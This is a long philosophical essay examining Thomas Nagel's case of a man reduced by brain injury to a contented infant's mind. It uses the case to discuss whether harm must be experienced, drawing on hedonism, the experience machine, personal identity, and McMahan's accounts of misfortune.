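# Nagel's contented infant and misfortune without unpleasant experience

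## Nagel's case and its place in his argument about death

In *Death*, an essay in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, Nagel (1970) asked whether it is a bad thing to die. Part of his answer rests on the case of an intelligent adult who survives a brain injury but is left with the mental condition of a contented infant. The man still has a few desires, which a custodian satisfies, and he is free from care. Nagel holds that most people would regard this as a severe misfortune, and "primarily, for the person himself", more than for his family or society.

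A misfortune here is something bad for the person it befalls, whether or not that person minds it. The injured man does not mind his condition and, with a competent custodian, may well be in better spirits than before. The case therefore tests the old and tempting idea that something a person never feels as bad cannot be bad for them. Nagel has to reject this idea to defend the common belief that death is an evil, because he takes death to be permanent, with no conscious survival after it.

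### Epicurus and the deprivation account

The classic denial that death is bad comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC). In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he wrote that death "is nothing to us", because good and bad are always a matter of what someone feels, and the dead feel nothing. He added that death has not come while we exist, and that once it has come we no longer exist. Epicureanism about death is the view that being dead is not bad for the one who has died.

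Epicurus was a hedonist who thought that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad. Hedonism is one form of experientialism, the view that a person's well-being (how good a life, or a stretch of it, is for the person who lives it) depends only on that person's experiences. Hedonism alone does not make death harmless. If pleasure is good, then a death that cuts off twenty enjoyable years looks bad. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, tries to reconcile this with Epicurus's claim that death is harmless. The reconstruction of Epicurus's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) adds the premise that something that is not itself a good or bad experience can be good or bad for us only by causing us to have good or bad experiences. Death causes no experiences, so on that premise it harms nobody.

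The premise is hard to believe. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents agony, even if it brings no pleasure later. The same drug is bad for someone who takes it just before a joyous occasion and sleeps through the event.

Prevention of this kind is what Nagel builds on. According to the deprivation account, death and similar losses are bad because of the goods they take away, and how they feel has nothing to do with it. Later writers state the account as a comparison between two whole lives. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* sets it out as a subtraction, which for harms comes to this:

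harm of an event = (value of the life the person would have had without it) − (value of the life the person has with it)

The value of a life is the sum of the goods in it less the evils. An event is bad for a person overall if her life would have had more value without it, and good for her if her life would have had less. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for twenty-five years and suffered for five. The longer life would have been better for her, so her death was bad for her. If she had instead faced twenty-five wretched years followed by five decent ones, the same painless death could have been good for her.

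The formula does not specify what makes a life good, and the size of the injured man's loss depends on that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his life up to the injury was worth 50, that the rest of it would have been worth 60 with his mind intact, and that his years as a contented infant are worth 10. The harm is then 110 − 60 = 50. A hedonist might find as much pleasure in the infant years as in the adult ones, value both at 60, and calculate a harm of zero. So the subtraction yields Nagel's verdict only if something the man lost was good for him apart from its pleasantness. Nagel thinks some things are good in this way, and he lists perception, desire, activity and thought, of which the injury leaves the man only a remnant. People widely regard these as great benefits in themselves, although they make misery possible as well as happiness.

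Nagel's case relies on a judgement about value that Aristotle had already made. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1174a1–3), Aristotle remarks that no one would choose to keep a child's intellect throughout life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Jeff McMahan quotes the line in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*. Nagel's case differs in that the man once had a greater intellect, while Aristotle's imagined person has a child's intellect all his life and so never loses anything.

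### Three difficulties for the idea of a pure loss

Nagel argues that if death is an evil, it must be one purely because of what is lost, since nobody really objects to the state of being dead. Shakespeare has been dead far longer than Proust but has not received more of the evil as a result. People would not pity someone who was frozen and later revived if he lost no waking life. Bare survival does not attract anyone either, since almost everybody would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later.

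Nagel counts three difficulties for an evil of this sort. The first is a doubt about whether anything can be bad for a man "without being positively unpleasant to him". The second is how to assign the loss to anyone. Before death the person has lost nothing yet, and afterwards there is no person, so the misfortune seems to have neither a subject (the individual for whom it is bad) nor a time. The third comes from Lucretius, the Roman follower of Epicurus, who argued that since nobody is troubled by the eternity before his own birth, nobody should be troubled by the eternity after death, which is its mirror image. In *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, Cyr treats subject and time as separate challenges and so counts four difficulties.

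Nagel uses the case of the brain-injured man to answer doubts about whether something can be bad for a person without being unpleasant, and about who bears the loss and when. It is much less obvious who bears the loss here than in Nagel's earlier example of a man whose friends betray him without his ever suffering for it, because the betrayed man is still present with his mind intact.

### The argument from the case

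Nagel bluntly states the objections an Epicurean might make to his verdict. The man does not mind his condition. He was in the same condition at three months old, "except that he is bigger", and nobody pitied him then. It is also unclear whom anyone would be pitying now, since the adult with his intelligence is gone and the creature who remains needs only "a full stomach and a dry diaper" to be happy.

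Nagel says that if these objections fail, it must be because they wrongly assume that whatever is good or bad for someone is a feature he has at a particular moment, which an observer could find by examining him only at that moment. Hunger and pain are such features. An observer who examined the injured man this way at any time after the accident would find nothing wrong with his lot. Nagel asks us to consider as well "the person he was, and the person he could be now", and against that background the injury is "a perfectly intelligible catastrophe". He proposes that, in general, the subject of most good and ill fortune is a person identified by "his history and his possibilities". The things that befall such a person may have no definite place in space and time, even though he does.

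Nagel starts from the misfortune as most people judge it and concludes that the assumption is arbitrary because it cannot accommodate that misfortune. He does not refute the assumption first. An Epicurean who is willing to say that the man is not badly off can therefore keep the assumption. But on Nagel's account, keeping it also means excluding much of what matters about success and failure, and about anything else in a life that takes the form of a process.

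The proposal also explains why Nagel can insist that a contented infant is not unfortunate, even though the infant and the injured man may have the same wants and satisfactions. The injury has cancelled the man's natural adult development, and his misfortune consists in the contrast between what he is and what he was or could have been. There is no such contrast for the infant, who has no adult abilities to have lost and has yet to grow up. Nagel admits that he still needs to set some limit on which unrealised possibilities count.

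Nagel's point about a person's history applies to more than injury and decline. Just before he introduces the injured man, he mentions someone "who wastes his life in the cheerful pursuit" of a way to communicate with asparagus plants. This man is uninjured and always in excellent spirits. An afternoon spent this way would be harmless, but he spends his life on something hopeless, and that is his misfortune. No one could learn this from how he feels on a given day, or by comparing his present abilities with his earlier ones, which may not have changed. The example does rely on the reader's sense that the pursuit is worthless, and a hedonist will reply that a cheerful life is a good one whatever it is spent on.

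### Two texts of the passage

The wording of the case differs between the 1970 printing in *Noûs* and a revised text of Nagel's essay that circulates online under the same date. The man's desires "are satisfied by a custodian" in *Noûs*, but "can be satisfied" by one in the online copy. A larger difference is that in *Noûs*, after saying that the man does not mind his condition, Nagel expresses "some doubt, in fact, whether he can be said to exist". He then begins a new paragraph by saying that the verdict that the man has suffered a misfortune faces the same objections as the view that death is an evil. The online copy has neither passage and goes straight to the remark about the age of three months, so a reader may take the objections for Nagel's own opinion until the next paragraph refers to them as objections.

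The missing text falls exactly between two occurrences of the phrase "does not mind his condition", so a copyist could easily have skipped from one to the other. The online copy has similar gaps elsewhere. In the discussion of Lucretius, it omits the text between two mentions of the time after a man's death, and the resulting sentence absurdly means that death also deprives him of the time before his birth. Cyr quotes the passage with both the revised "can be satisfied" and the doubt. A copying error is the most likely explanation, and nothing in either text suggests that Nagel withdrew the doubt.

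The doubt about whether the man still exists brings the case closer to death. Cyr uses the case against the argument that death has no subject, reasoning that if the man can be the victim of a misfortune despite this doubt, then perhaps the dead can be victims too.

### From the injured man to death

When a man dies, Nagel writes, we are left with a corpse, which can suffer only the kind of mishap that happens to furniture. The man, not the corpse, is a proper object of pity, because he has lost his life, and if he had not died he would have gone on living it and having whatever good there is in that. Nagel is applying to death the account suggested for "the case of dementia", his label for the injured man. We know who suffered the loss and when and where he lived, but the misfortune itself is harder to locate. Nagel is content to say that the man's life is over and there will never be any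 more of it.

Nagel insists that a loss must be a loss for someone who exists at some time. Beethoven may have regretted having no children, but this was not a misfortune for the children he never had.

Nagel's answer to Lucretius also depends on what was possible for the man. He would have lived through the time after his death had he not died when he did. But Nagel argues that anyone born substantially earlier would have been someone else, so a man's birth does not deprive him of any earlier years. The objection about the three-month-old has much the same form as the one from Lucretius. In each, a later state is just like an earlier one that nobody regretted, so it is unclear why anyone should regret the later one. Nagel does not draw the parallel, but his answers are similar too. The injury deprived the man of an adult life he could have been leading, whereas infancy did not, because he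 could not have been leading one at three months.

In a footnote to the revised text, Nagel says his answer to Lucretius troubles him. He borrows a fantasy from Robert Nozick in which people develop from spores that have existed indefinitely. The spores normally hatch within the last hundred years of their existence, but then someone finds a way to hatch them early, and the people who emerge have thousands of years of active life before them. In that world, a person who hatched late could regret the many earlier years he had missed, but his regret would differ from what many people feel about death. Nagel concludes that analyzing death as a loss of possibilities leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness. This is a serious admission about death, but it does less damage to his verdict on the injured man, which rests entirely on what the injury took from him.

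## Does the case show that harm need not be experienced?

Philosophers have made several claims about how harm depends on experience, and Nagel's verdict on the injured man conflicts with only some of them. The strongest claim is that a harm must feel unpleasant to the person harmed. A weaker claim, the experience requirement, is that nothing benefits or harms someone unless it affects that person's experiences in some way. Experientialism is the view that well-being depends only on experiences.

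In his 1988 article *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan calls the bold claim the Narrow Experience Requirement and the weaker one the Wide Experience Requirement. Nobody experiences being dead as bad, so under the Narrow Requirement death cannot be bad for the person who dies. The Wide Requirement allows death to be bad for that person because it limits or ends their experience. McMahan distinguishes both from an Existence Requirement, under which a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs. He imagines a man on a remote island whose life's work collapses at home on a Friday. A shark kills the man on Sunday, a day before the news would have reached him. The collapse can count as his misfortune under the Existence Requirement, because he existed on Friday, but not under the Narrow Requirement, because he never knew of it.

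The injured man never feels his condition as bad, so if he has suffered a misfortune, the Narrow Requirement is false. The case is consistent with the experience requirement, because the injury changes his experience about as much as anything short of death could. Whether it is also consistent with experientialism depends on how much good experience he has lost, which Nagel does not say.

### Counting the loss in pleasure

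Suppose, with invented figures, that the man would have lived forty more years with his mind intact and enjoyed 10 units of pleasure a year, after subtracting pain. That makes 400 units. As a contented infant he lives equally long but enjoys only 6 units a year, which makes 240. A hedonist finds a loss of 160 units here without finding any pain, and can agree with Nagel that the injury was a severe misfortune for the man himself. The answer changes with the pleasantness of the infant years:

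| Pleasure per year after the injury | Total over forty years | Compared with 400 units as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | loss of 160 |
| 10 | 400 | no loss |
| 12 | 480 | gain of 80 |

Nagel and the hedonist disagree only in the lower two rows of the table. At 12 units, the hedonist even has to say that the injury was good luck.

If the units measure only pleasure, even these versions mainly test hedonism. An experientialist who values other qualities of experience can say that the man now has as much pleasure as before but much poorer experiences. A test of experientialism in general needs units that cover everything that makes an experience good, and the reader has to imagine an infant's days as equal to an adult's in all of it. That is hard to imagine, so an intuition about it deserves less confidence than the intuition about Nagel's original case. The case cannot test the experience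 requirement, whatever the numbers, because the injury transforms the man's experiences in every row.

### Bramble's route from experience to hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that the experience requirement is the best reason to be a hedonist. If things must affect our experiences to benefit or harm us, this is probably because benefiting and harming consist in changing experiences, and the changes that count are probably changes in pleasure and pain. Someone might keep the requirement and avoid hedonism by holding that a benefit needs both pleasure and something outside the mind, such as real fame. Bramble replies that this view violates the requirement, because a woman who lost her fame without hearing of it would be worse off even though her experience had not changed.

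Many people feel that an event does not "touch" someone if it makes no difference to their experience. Bramble offers readers who do not share this feeling an argument about the dead. If success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could benefit them after death. But Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson died with their work almost entirely unappreciated, and their enormous later fame has not made their lives any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing benefits the dead and that the living benefit only through their experiences.

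Like Bramble, McMahan doubts that the moment of death could make so much difference, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He finds it hard to believe that the islander's misfortune depends on whether his work collapsed shortly before or shortly after the shark attack, and he takes this as a reason to accept that people can suffer misfortunes after death. The choice between the two views depends on whether one is surer about Van Gogh or about the islander. Bramble admits that his argument is not decisive, because posthumous goods might be real but always slight, though he cannot think of a principled reason why they would always be slight.

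Bramble can agree with Nagel that the injury, as Nagel describes it, harms the man. In Bramble's view, to harm someone is to make her life as a whole worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been, and an injury that deprives a man of 160 units of pleasure does that. The adjusted versions of the case pose a harder problem for a hedonist.

A hedonist could accept the result and explain why it sounds wrong. Bramble reports that Chris Heathwood gives this kind of defence for the case of Porky, an imaginary man who spends many happy years on obscene pleasures in a pigsty. Heathwood suggests that people notice the lack of dignity, virtue or achievement in such a life and mistake it for a lack of well-being. People could be making the same mistake about the injured man. Bramble thinks this concedes too much, and argues that the pleasures of love, learning and art are better than bodily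 ones even by a hedonist's standard.

He argues in part that bodily pleasures are easy to notice without being especially pleasurable. They start suddenly and have a definite place in the body. The pleasures of friendship or a good novel build slowly, spread through all of our experience, and hold our attention on the friend or the book, so we underestimate them. If this is right, a contented infant's days could hardly be worth 10 units.

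Bramble also holds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that introduces nothing new in kind, adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime well-being. This reply works even if we stipulate 12 units a year, and it lets the hedonist pity the man and not the infant. A full stomach and a dry diaper are new pleasures for the infant, but the man had them all decades ago. However, Bramble has to explain why a familiar morning coffee seems worth having. He answers that such pleasures are often subtly new, or else refresh us for new ones to come. The injured man has few new pleasures to come, so on this view his forty contented years do him almost no good. That is harder to believe than anything Nagel says about him.

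Lennon's *The Value of Cognitive Experience* offers the hedonist a simpler explanation. Lennon imagines a dinner guest who suddenly loses all experience of thinking and understanding but can still taste the wine. According to Lennon, the guest's well-being falls, though not to zero, because thought greatly widens the range of things a person can enjoy. The guest can no longer get a joke or be pleased that the other guests are getting along. But thought also widens the range of things that can distress us, and Lennon accepts that a pig may have a better life than a person who has the same sensory pleasure but also a broken friendship. An adult with enough such troubles could still be better off, by the hedonist's count, with an infant's mind.

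### Kraut and the orders of value

In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Richard Kraut (2017) avoids much of this difficulty by giving up the hedonist's restriction to pleasure. He holds that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiential, and that pleasure is only one of them. Someone eager to hear a new orchestra, for example, would be deeply disappointed to receive the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

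J. M. E. McTaggart claimed that an oyster-like life of faint pleasure would be better than the best human life if it lasted long enough. Kraut replies that some goods are of a higher order than others, meaning that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Similarly, a student who writes many C papers is worse than one who writes a few A papers.

Kraut's *The Quality of Life* (2018) has a section on "Nagel's brain-damaged man". As McMahan explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kraut puts the man and the infant at the same level of well-being. The man's misfortune is that he is much worse off than he was and might have been. Kraut denies that having once been better off makes the man's present life worse. Kraut can therefore reach Nagel's verdict at 10 units of pleasure a year, or at 12, and remain an experientialist, because the man has lost experiences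 of a higher order.

McMahan doubts that the gap between the orders is so great. Basking in the sun with an empty mind is an oyster-like pleasure, yet at some moments it is preferable to great music. A castaway might have little besides sun, warm water and coconuts and still have a life worth living. McMahan thinks the degraded state itself can be bad for a formerly intelligent person in contented dementia, and that its badness can outweigh the pleasures. This is incompatible with experientialism, because the badness does not lie in any experience. But McMahan admits that he has no good answer to why the same state is not degrading for an infant who will become a person. Kraut does not face that question, since he thinks the infant and the person with dementia are equally well off at the time. Nagel's case gives no reason to prefer McMahan's view to Kraut's unless one already believes that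 the man's present life is bad for him, which Nagel's verdict does not require.

### The experience machine

A hedonist can also refuse to trust the intuition that the man is unfortunate at 10 or 12 units. Philosophers have debated such intuitions mostly in connection with Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick imagined a device that would give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. If experientialism is true, life in the machine is the best life available, but Nozick expected most people to refuse it.

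Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, argues that refusing to enter the experience machine would prove little, because people want things besides their own well-being. She would refuse because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, whether or not knowing is good for her. Nobody can set such motives aside in advance without already having a theory of well-being. Hawkins adds that the example, if it succeeds, shows only that life in the machine is not the best life. It could still be better than many real lives.

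She prefers a version she takes from Roger Crisp, in which Molly lives a hundred happy years in the real world. Scientists connect her twin, Polly, to the machine at birth. Polly has the same experiences as Molly and dies content. An experientialist has to say that the two lives were equally good for the people who lived them. Those who think Molly's was better can point to Polly's unfulfilled desires or her ignorance of the truth about her life.

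The twins' experiences are identical, so their case tests experientialism directly, without the stipulations that Nagel's needs. But Polly has an adult's thoughts and feelings, and what she lacks is outside her mind, whereas the injured man has lost much of his mind and nobody is deceiving him. Someone could therefore think Polly worse off because she is deceived and still see no misfortune in the man's life at 10 units a year. The failure of experientialism is not enough to establish Nagel's verdict on that version, because one also has to hold that thought and activity of the kind the man lost are good in themselves.

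Hawkins also points out that one can reject experientialism and keep an experience requirement. She describes, without defending it, a view on which the facts of people's lives are good for them only if they know about them. This view fails the requirement as Bramble words it, for the same reason the view about fame does, because a woman could lose a good she had known about without any change in how her life felt. The view meets Hawkins's version, which requires only that whatever affects a person's well-being enter her experience.

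In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) discusses several attempts to explain away the intuition that life in the machine is not best. Fear or revulsion at the tank may distort people's judgement, or they may be responding to the thought that such a life is meaningless. Crisp suggests that valuing honesty and real accomplishment helped early humans survive and reproduce. Bramble, who shares the intuition despite being a hedonist, asks how such a preference could lead people to believe that contact with reality is good for others too, and which intuitions about well-being could be trusted if these could not.

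Some of these explanations fit the injured man better than others. Fear of brain damage and distaste for diapers could easily affect a reader's verdict, and a reader told to imagine 12 units a year may go on picturing 6. A preference for reality over illusion is irrelevant, because the man is under no illusion. The hedonist therefore has some reason to distrust the intuition about the adjusted versions, but doesn't need to distrust the intuition about the original case, because hedonism already allows for a loss there.

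### Rosenbaum, Fischer and the possibility of experience

The experience requirement is too weak for an Epicurean, since death affects people's experiences by ending them. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, defends Epicurus with a different principle, that nothing is bad for people unless they can experience it at some point. People can experience only what begins before they die. Being dead does not begin before they die, so it is not bad for them.

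Rosenbaum supports the principle with the example of a man who has never been able to hear and never will. He argues that a terrible performance of a Mozart symphony cannot be bad for this man, because it cannot affect him. The argument is persuasive about the performance, but the injured man's situation is more like going deaf. Someone who goes deaf misses good concerts as well as bad ones, and the example gives no reason to think that losing one's hearing is harmless.

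Rosenbaum takes experiencing a state to require at least being causally affected by it. He leaves open whether awareness is also necessary, and says that in one sense people undergo low-level radiation without being aware of it. This lets him answer two of Nagel's examples, in which a man's friends betray him behind his back or false rumours ruin his reputation. Rosenbaum grants that these may be bad for a man who never learns of them, because the man could still experience them, but he denies that anything a person cannot experience can hurt them. Nagel would object that this reverses the explanation, since he thinks discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. Rosenbaum does not discuss the brain injury case.

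Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, thinks the injury shows that a harm need not even be able to cause its victim anything unpleasant. The betrayal does not show this, because the betrayed man might find out, and someone could say that this possibility is what makes the betrayal bad for him. The injured man cannot have any unpleasant experiences as a result of his injury, yet in Fischer's view it has harmed him.

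But Rosenbaum's principle does not mention unpleasantness. In his causal sense, the injured man can experience what has happened to him, because the injury has affected his whole mental life. The case therefore meets Rosenbaum's condition and is not a counterexample. It also resembles what he regards as a typical loss, in which a person has something, then lacks it, and still exists afterwards. Fischer's reply would succeed if experiencing a loss meant being aware of it as a loss, which the man cannot be. Rosenbaum does not have to accept that reading, and he explicitly allows for experience without awareness.

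Fischer's other example, in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life* (2022), is a more direct challenge. He adds to Nagel's betrayal case a guard called White, who stands ready to stop any news of the betrayal from reaching the victim. White would block any phone call to her and set off the security system if someone came to the door. Nobody tries to reach her, so White never acts, and the betrayal happens just as it would have without him. Fischer concludes that if the betrayal harmed her without White there, it also harms her when he is there, although she can no longer find out about it or be affected by it in any other way.

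Fischer models the case of White on Harry Frankfurt's examples about moral responsibility, in which a man acts on his own while someone waits in the background to make him act that way if he wavers. Philosophers dispute what those examples prove, and Fischer says it is similarly unclear whether the case of White refutes the demand for possible experience, though he believes it does. An Epicurean could answer that the betrayed woman can still have experiences and lacks only the opportunity on this occasion, whereas Rosenbaum's deaf man and the dead lack the ability itself. This answer is open to the objection that White prevents her from experiencing the betrayal as completely as deafness prevents the man from hearing the symphony.

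The betrayal is also a harder case for Kraut than the brain injury, because it leaves the victim's experiences unchanged. His book has a section on Nagel's example, but in his lectures he sets false friends aside. He suggests there that even if such cases show that some goods are not experiential, enough good experience might still be worth more than any amount of those other goods, and experientialism would then be very close to the truth.

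Rosenbaum can accept that the brain injury was bad for the man and still deny that death is bad for anyone, because the man still exists after the injury and can be affected by it. Martha Nussbaum draws a similar contrast in objecting to Nagel. The contrast depends on the contented patient being the same person as the intelligent adult, and in the *Noûs* text Nagel expressed some doubt that the man still exists.

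## Who suffers the misfortune, and compared with what?

Nussbaum objects that the people in Nagel's examples are still alive. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), a study of Hellenistic philosophy, she reconstructs the Epicurean argument from the premise that an event can be good or bad for someone only if that person exists at the time as a subject of at least possible experience. Nagel's betrayed man and injured man look like counterexamples. In her reply, quoted in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (Fischer 1999), she says that the betrayed man is clearly the same person throughout. The injured man is "continuous with and very plausibly identical with the former adult", which in her view explains at least part of the force of the claim that the adult has lost something. Death leaves nobody who could be identical with the victim, so she finds it unclear how death diminishes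 a life that is already over.

### Does the man survive the injury?

The objection leads to a dilemma. If the man survives, his misfortune has a living victim, so the case may show that something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it, but not that anything can be bad for the dead. If he does not survive, the injury was a kind of death, after which his body went on living with a much simpler mind. An Epicurean who denies that death is bad for the person who dies has no reason to make an exception for this kind of death.

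Two of the objections that Nagel gives the Epicurean conflict over whether a person can exist with an infant's mind. The remark that the man was in the same condition at three months assumes that he was once that infant, and so that a person can. The question "who is there to pity?" suggests otherwise. An Epicurean who uses both has to explain why an infant's mind is enough for the person to exist at the start of life but not after the injury. One possible explanation is that the infant's mind grows gradually into the adult's, while the injury suddenly breaks the connection.

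Nagel's view of death rests on more than this case. Right after drawing his conclusion from it, he writes that "we can go further", and that some goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances outside his place and time. For example, he thinks breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. For certain purposes, Nagel says, we can treat time as just another type of distance.

Fischer uses the same analogy against Nussbaum. He imagines a parent in the United States whose daughter dies in an accident while trekking in the Himalayas. The parent dies of a heart attack five minutes later, before the news could have arrived, yet Fischer thinks the daughter's death was bad for the parent during those five minutes. If something far away in space can be bad for us even though we cannot learn of it, perhaps something far away in time can be too. But the parent is alive when the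 accident happens, so the example alone counts only against the requirement of possible experience. Extending it to the dead depends on the analogy, and an Epicurean can answer that a dead parent, unlike one on another continent, does not exist.

Posthumous examples challenge the premise more directly. In Nagel's example, readers come to believe after an author's death that his brother wrote his books. Cyr adds a concession Nussbaum made in 2013 about Virgil, who is said to have asked for the *Aeneid* to be burned at his death. Had it been burned, the poem would not have had its enormous influence, and Nussbaum finds it "not implausible" that such later events alter the significance of Virgil's life of striving. Cyr thinks it is also plausible that the burning would have been bad for Virgil. A convinced Epicurean will deny this, and Cyr concludes that neither side has an example that would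 persuade the other.

Even if we accept the Virgil example, it does not show that death is bad. Burning the poem would have changed what Virgil's work amounted to. Death prevents further life, but it need not make anything already done less successful. Accepting the example does weaken the rule that a misfortune needs a victim who exists when it occurs, which Nussbaum had relied on to distinguish the injured man from the dead.

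### Three views of personal identity

Whether the man survives depends on what makes someone the same individual over time. If we are organisms, he survives, because the same animal is still alive. On this view, he would also survive in a permanent coma, which most people think is no better than death. Anyone who holds this view and thinks such a coma is bad for the patient has to give up Nussbaum's original requirement of possible experience, though they can still insist that the victim must exist.

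McMahan ties identity to the capacity for consciousness. On his view, as Millum explains in *Age and Death* (2015), an individual continues to exist as long as the brain areas that produce consciousness remain continuous enough to keep supporting it. The injured man meets this condition. But McMahan thinks identity gives people only a minimal reason to care about their own future. The rest depends largely on psychological unity, meaning how much of a person's mental life lasts, how rich it is, and how far earlier and later states refer to one another. There would be very little unity between the intelligent adult and the contented infant.

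This makes the loss larger from the adult's point of view. In the earlier invented figures, the rest of his life is worth 60 with his mind intact and 10 as a contented infant, so he loses 50. If just before the injury he has only a tenth as much reason to care about the infant years as about the adult ones, the infant years count for 1 and the loss becomes 59. He would lose 60 if he died painlessly, so on this view the injury is nearly as bad for him as death, even though he survives it.

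One could instead hold that a continuing capacity for consciousness is enough for full concern about one's future. Suppose a patient has an operation without anaesthetic and is in so much pain that she cannot think of anything else. She cannot access her memories and beliefs while it lasts, but this does not seem to make the pain less bad for her or give her less reason to fear it. If so, a person has reason to fear a painful dementia even if none of his memories will survive. The comparison is imperfect, since the patient gets her memories back afterwards. The injured man has no pain to fear, so for him the main consequence of this view is that his infant pleasures count in full, which brings the loss back down to 50.

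If identity requires the same psychology, Nagel's phrase "the intelligent adult has disappeared" is literally true. The Epicurean can then deny that there is any misfortune, because the adult no longer exists to suffer it.

If McMahan reads her correctly, Nussbaum's objection to Nagel fits poorly with her own view of what it is to be human. The objection relies on the damaged man very plausibly being the former adult. But in essays from 1988 to 1995, which McMahan discusses in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), she argues that certain capacities are essential to being human, and that nobody can stop being human and still exist. McMahan points out that some impairments would then end a person's existence even though consciousness remained, which he finds implausible.

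### McMahan's four standards

If the man does survive, he may have the same level of well-being as a healthy infant or a contented dog, yet nobody thinks the infant or the dog is unfortunate. McMahan explains this by distinguishing an individual's level of well-being from how well off it is, which depends on comparing that level with some standard. He also distinguishes being badly off from having suffered a harm. A multimillionaire who loses a million dollars has suffered a harm but is not badly off. The subtraction in the deprivation account measures the harm of an event, whereas McMahan wants a baseline for judging someone's continuing state.

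McMahan thinks most people favour what he calls the Species Norm Account. It counts a being as unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels made possible by the mental capacities characteristic of its species. On this account, Nagel's man is unfortunate and the dog is not. McMahan doesn't use the species' average well-being as the standard, because there have been times when almost everyone's life was miserable, and we want to be able to say that almost everyone was unfortunate then.

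McMahan's main counterexample is a chimpanzee engineered to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. By the norm for chimpanzees nothing is wrong with it, but McMahan thinks it is as clearly unfortunate as a human would be after a comparable loss. He then imagines that such enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The norm for the species would rise, and by that norm the ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate although nothing in their own lives had changed.

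Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, is not persuaded by either example. He proposes a hybrid view on which the injured chimpanzee has lost something relative to its own capacities, but does not suffer the further deprivation of falling short of its species norm. He also sees nothing absurd in a species norm that changes. On his view, if human beings became far more intelligent, someone born with what is now normal intelligence would suffer a tragic deprivation. McMahan considers a similar case, in which a person wakes to find that everyone else has become much cleverer overnight. He agrees that this person would be unfortunate, but explains it by loneliness, competitive disadvantage and the person's identification with the others. Colonists on a distant planet who heard of this change on Earth would probably not feel unfortunate.

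A species norm also has trouble with infants, who can enjoy far less than adults. Letting the norm vary with age would answer the objection about the three-month-old, since the man's condition was normal at three months and is not normal now. But McMahan points out that some mental decline is normal in extreme old age, so under such a norm we couldn't call that decline a misfortune.

The Individual Possibility Account replaces the species standard with the well-being that an individual could have had with the best mental endowment it might have been born with. Nagel's man was born with a good endowment, so he is unfortunate by this standard too. But some changes to a person's genes might have produced a different person. Two people with the same impairment could then differ in how unfortunate they were, merely because one could have been born without it and the other could not. If instead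 genetic enhancement never changes who someone is, the standard becomes far too demanding. Dogs and all of us could have been born with much greater intelligence, so we would all be unfortunate.

McMahan next imagines a case close to Nagel's, in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell has a stroke that leaves him with the well-being of a contented dog. He compares Russell with a man of very limited intelligence whom a stroke reduces to the same level, and with a third man who has been at that level since birth. All three are equally far below the human norm, but McMahan thinks Russell is the most unfortunate and the man impaired from birth the least. Russell's condition may be worse in itself because it is a less fitting end to his life, or it may do more damage to the value of his life as a whole.

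Russell's present capacities cannot be the standard, because he may be doing very well by them. The Peak Capacity Account instead uses the highest capacities an individual has ever reached. This matches Nagel's instruction to consider "the person he was", and it makes Nagel's man very badly off. But the account fails for an infant whose brain damage stops all further mental development. She may always do as well as her highest capacities have allowed, yet most people would think her unfortunate, and more so as she grew older.

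McMahan therefore prefers the Native Potential Account, which also counts the capacities that an individual had the inborn potential to develop. By this standard, Nagel's man, Russell and the injured infant are all unfortunate. McMahan raises four objections to the account and concedes that he cannot answer all of them.

McMahan imagines the injured infant in a hospital cot next to an infant with the same mental capacities who never had the potential for more. It seems arbitrary to call only one of them unfortunate. He suspects that this impression comes from forgetting their histories. If doctors could either repair the injured infant's brain or enlarge the other's, but not both, he thinks the repair would seem more important.

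Another objection is that the account makes Russell and the injured infant equally badly off if the infant had Russell's potential. McMahan thinks it is worse to lose a capacity than to lose only the potential for it, so he would give more weight to the gap between a person's well-being and the capacities that person has actually had. This is a reason to think Nagel's man is worse off than an infant with the same injury.

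The account also seems to make every healthy infant deeply unfortunate, since it has a great deal of unrealised potential. McMahan replies that potential matters here only when someone has failed to realise it, for example because of an injury or a lack of education. A healthy infant has not yet had the chance to realise its potential. This gives Nagel a principled reason for his claim that a contented infant is not unfortunate.

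McMahan has no answer to the objection that he cannot say where potential ends. Even a healthy child needs care and teaching to develop a normal mind. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that people born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. We say something similar of people who think better when given a chemical their brains lack. It is hard to say why grafting in new brain tissue should be different. But if any treatment that leaves someone the same individual can reveal potential, a technique for making animals more intelligent would make them all unfortunate. This problem largely does not affect the case of Nagel's man, because he had adult capacities before the injury and is badly off even by the Peak Capacity Account.

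### People with severe impairments from birth

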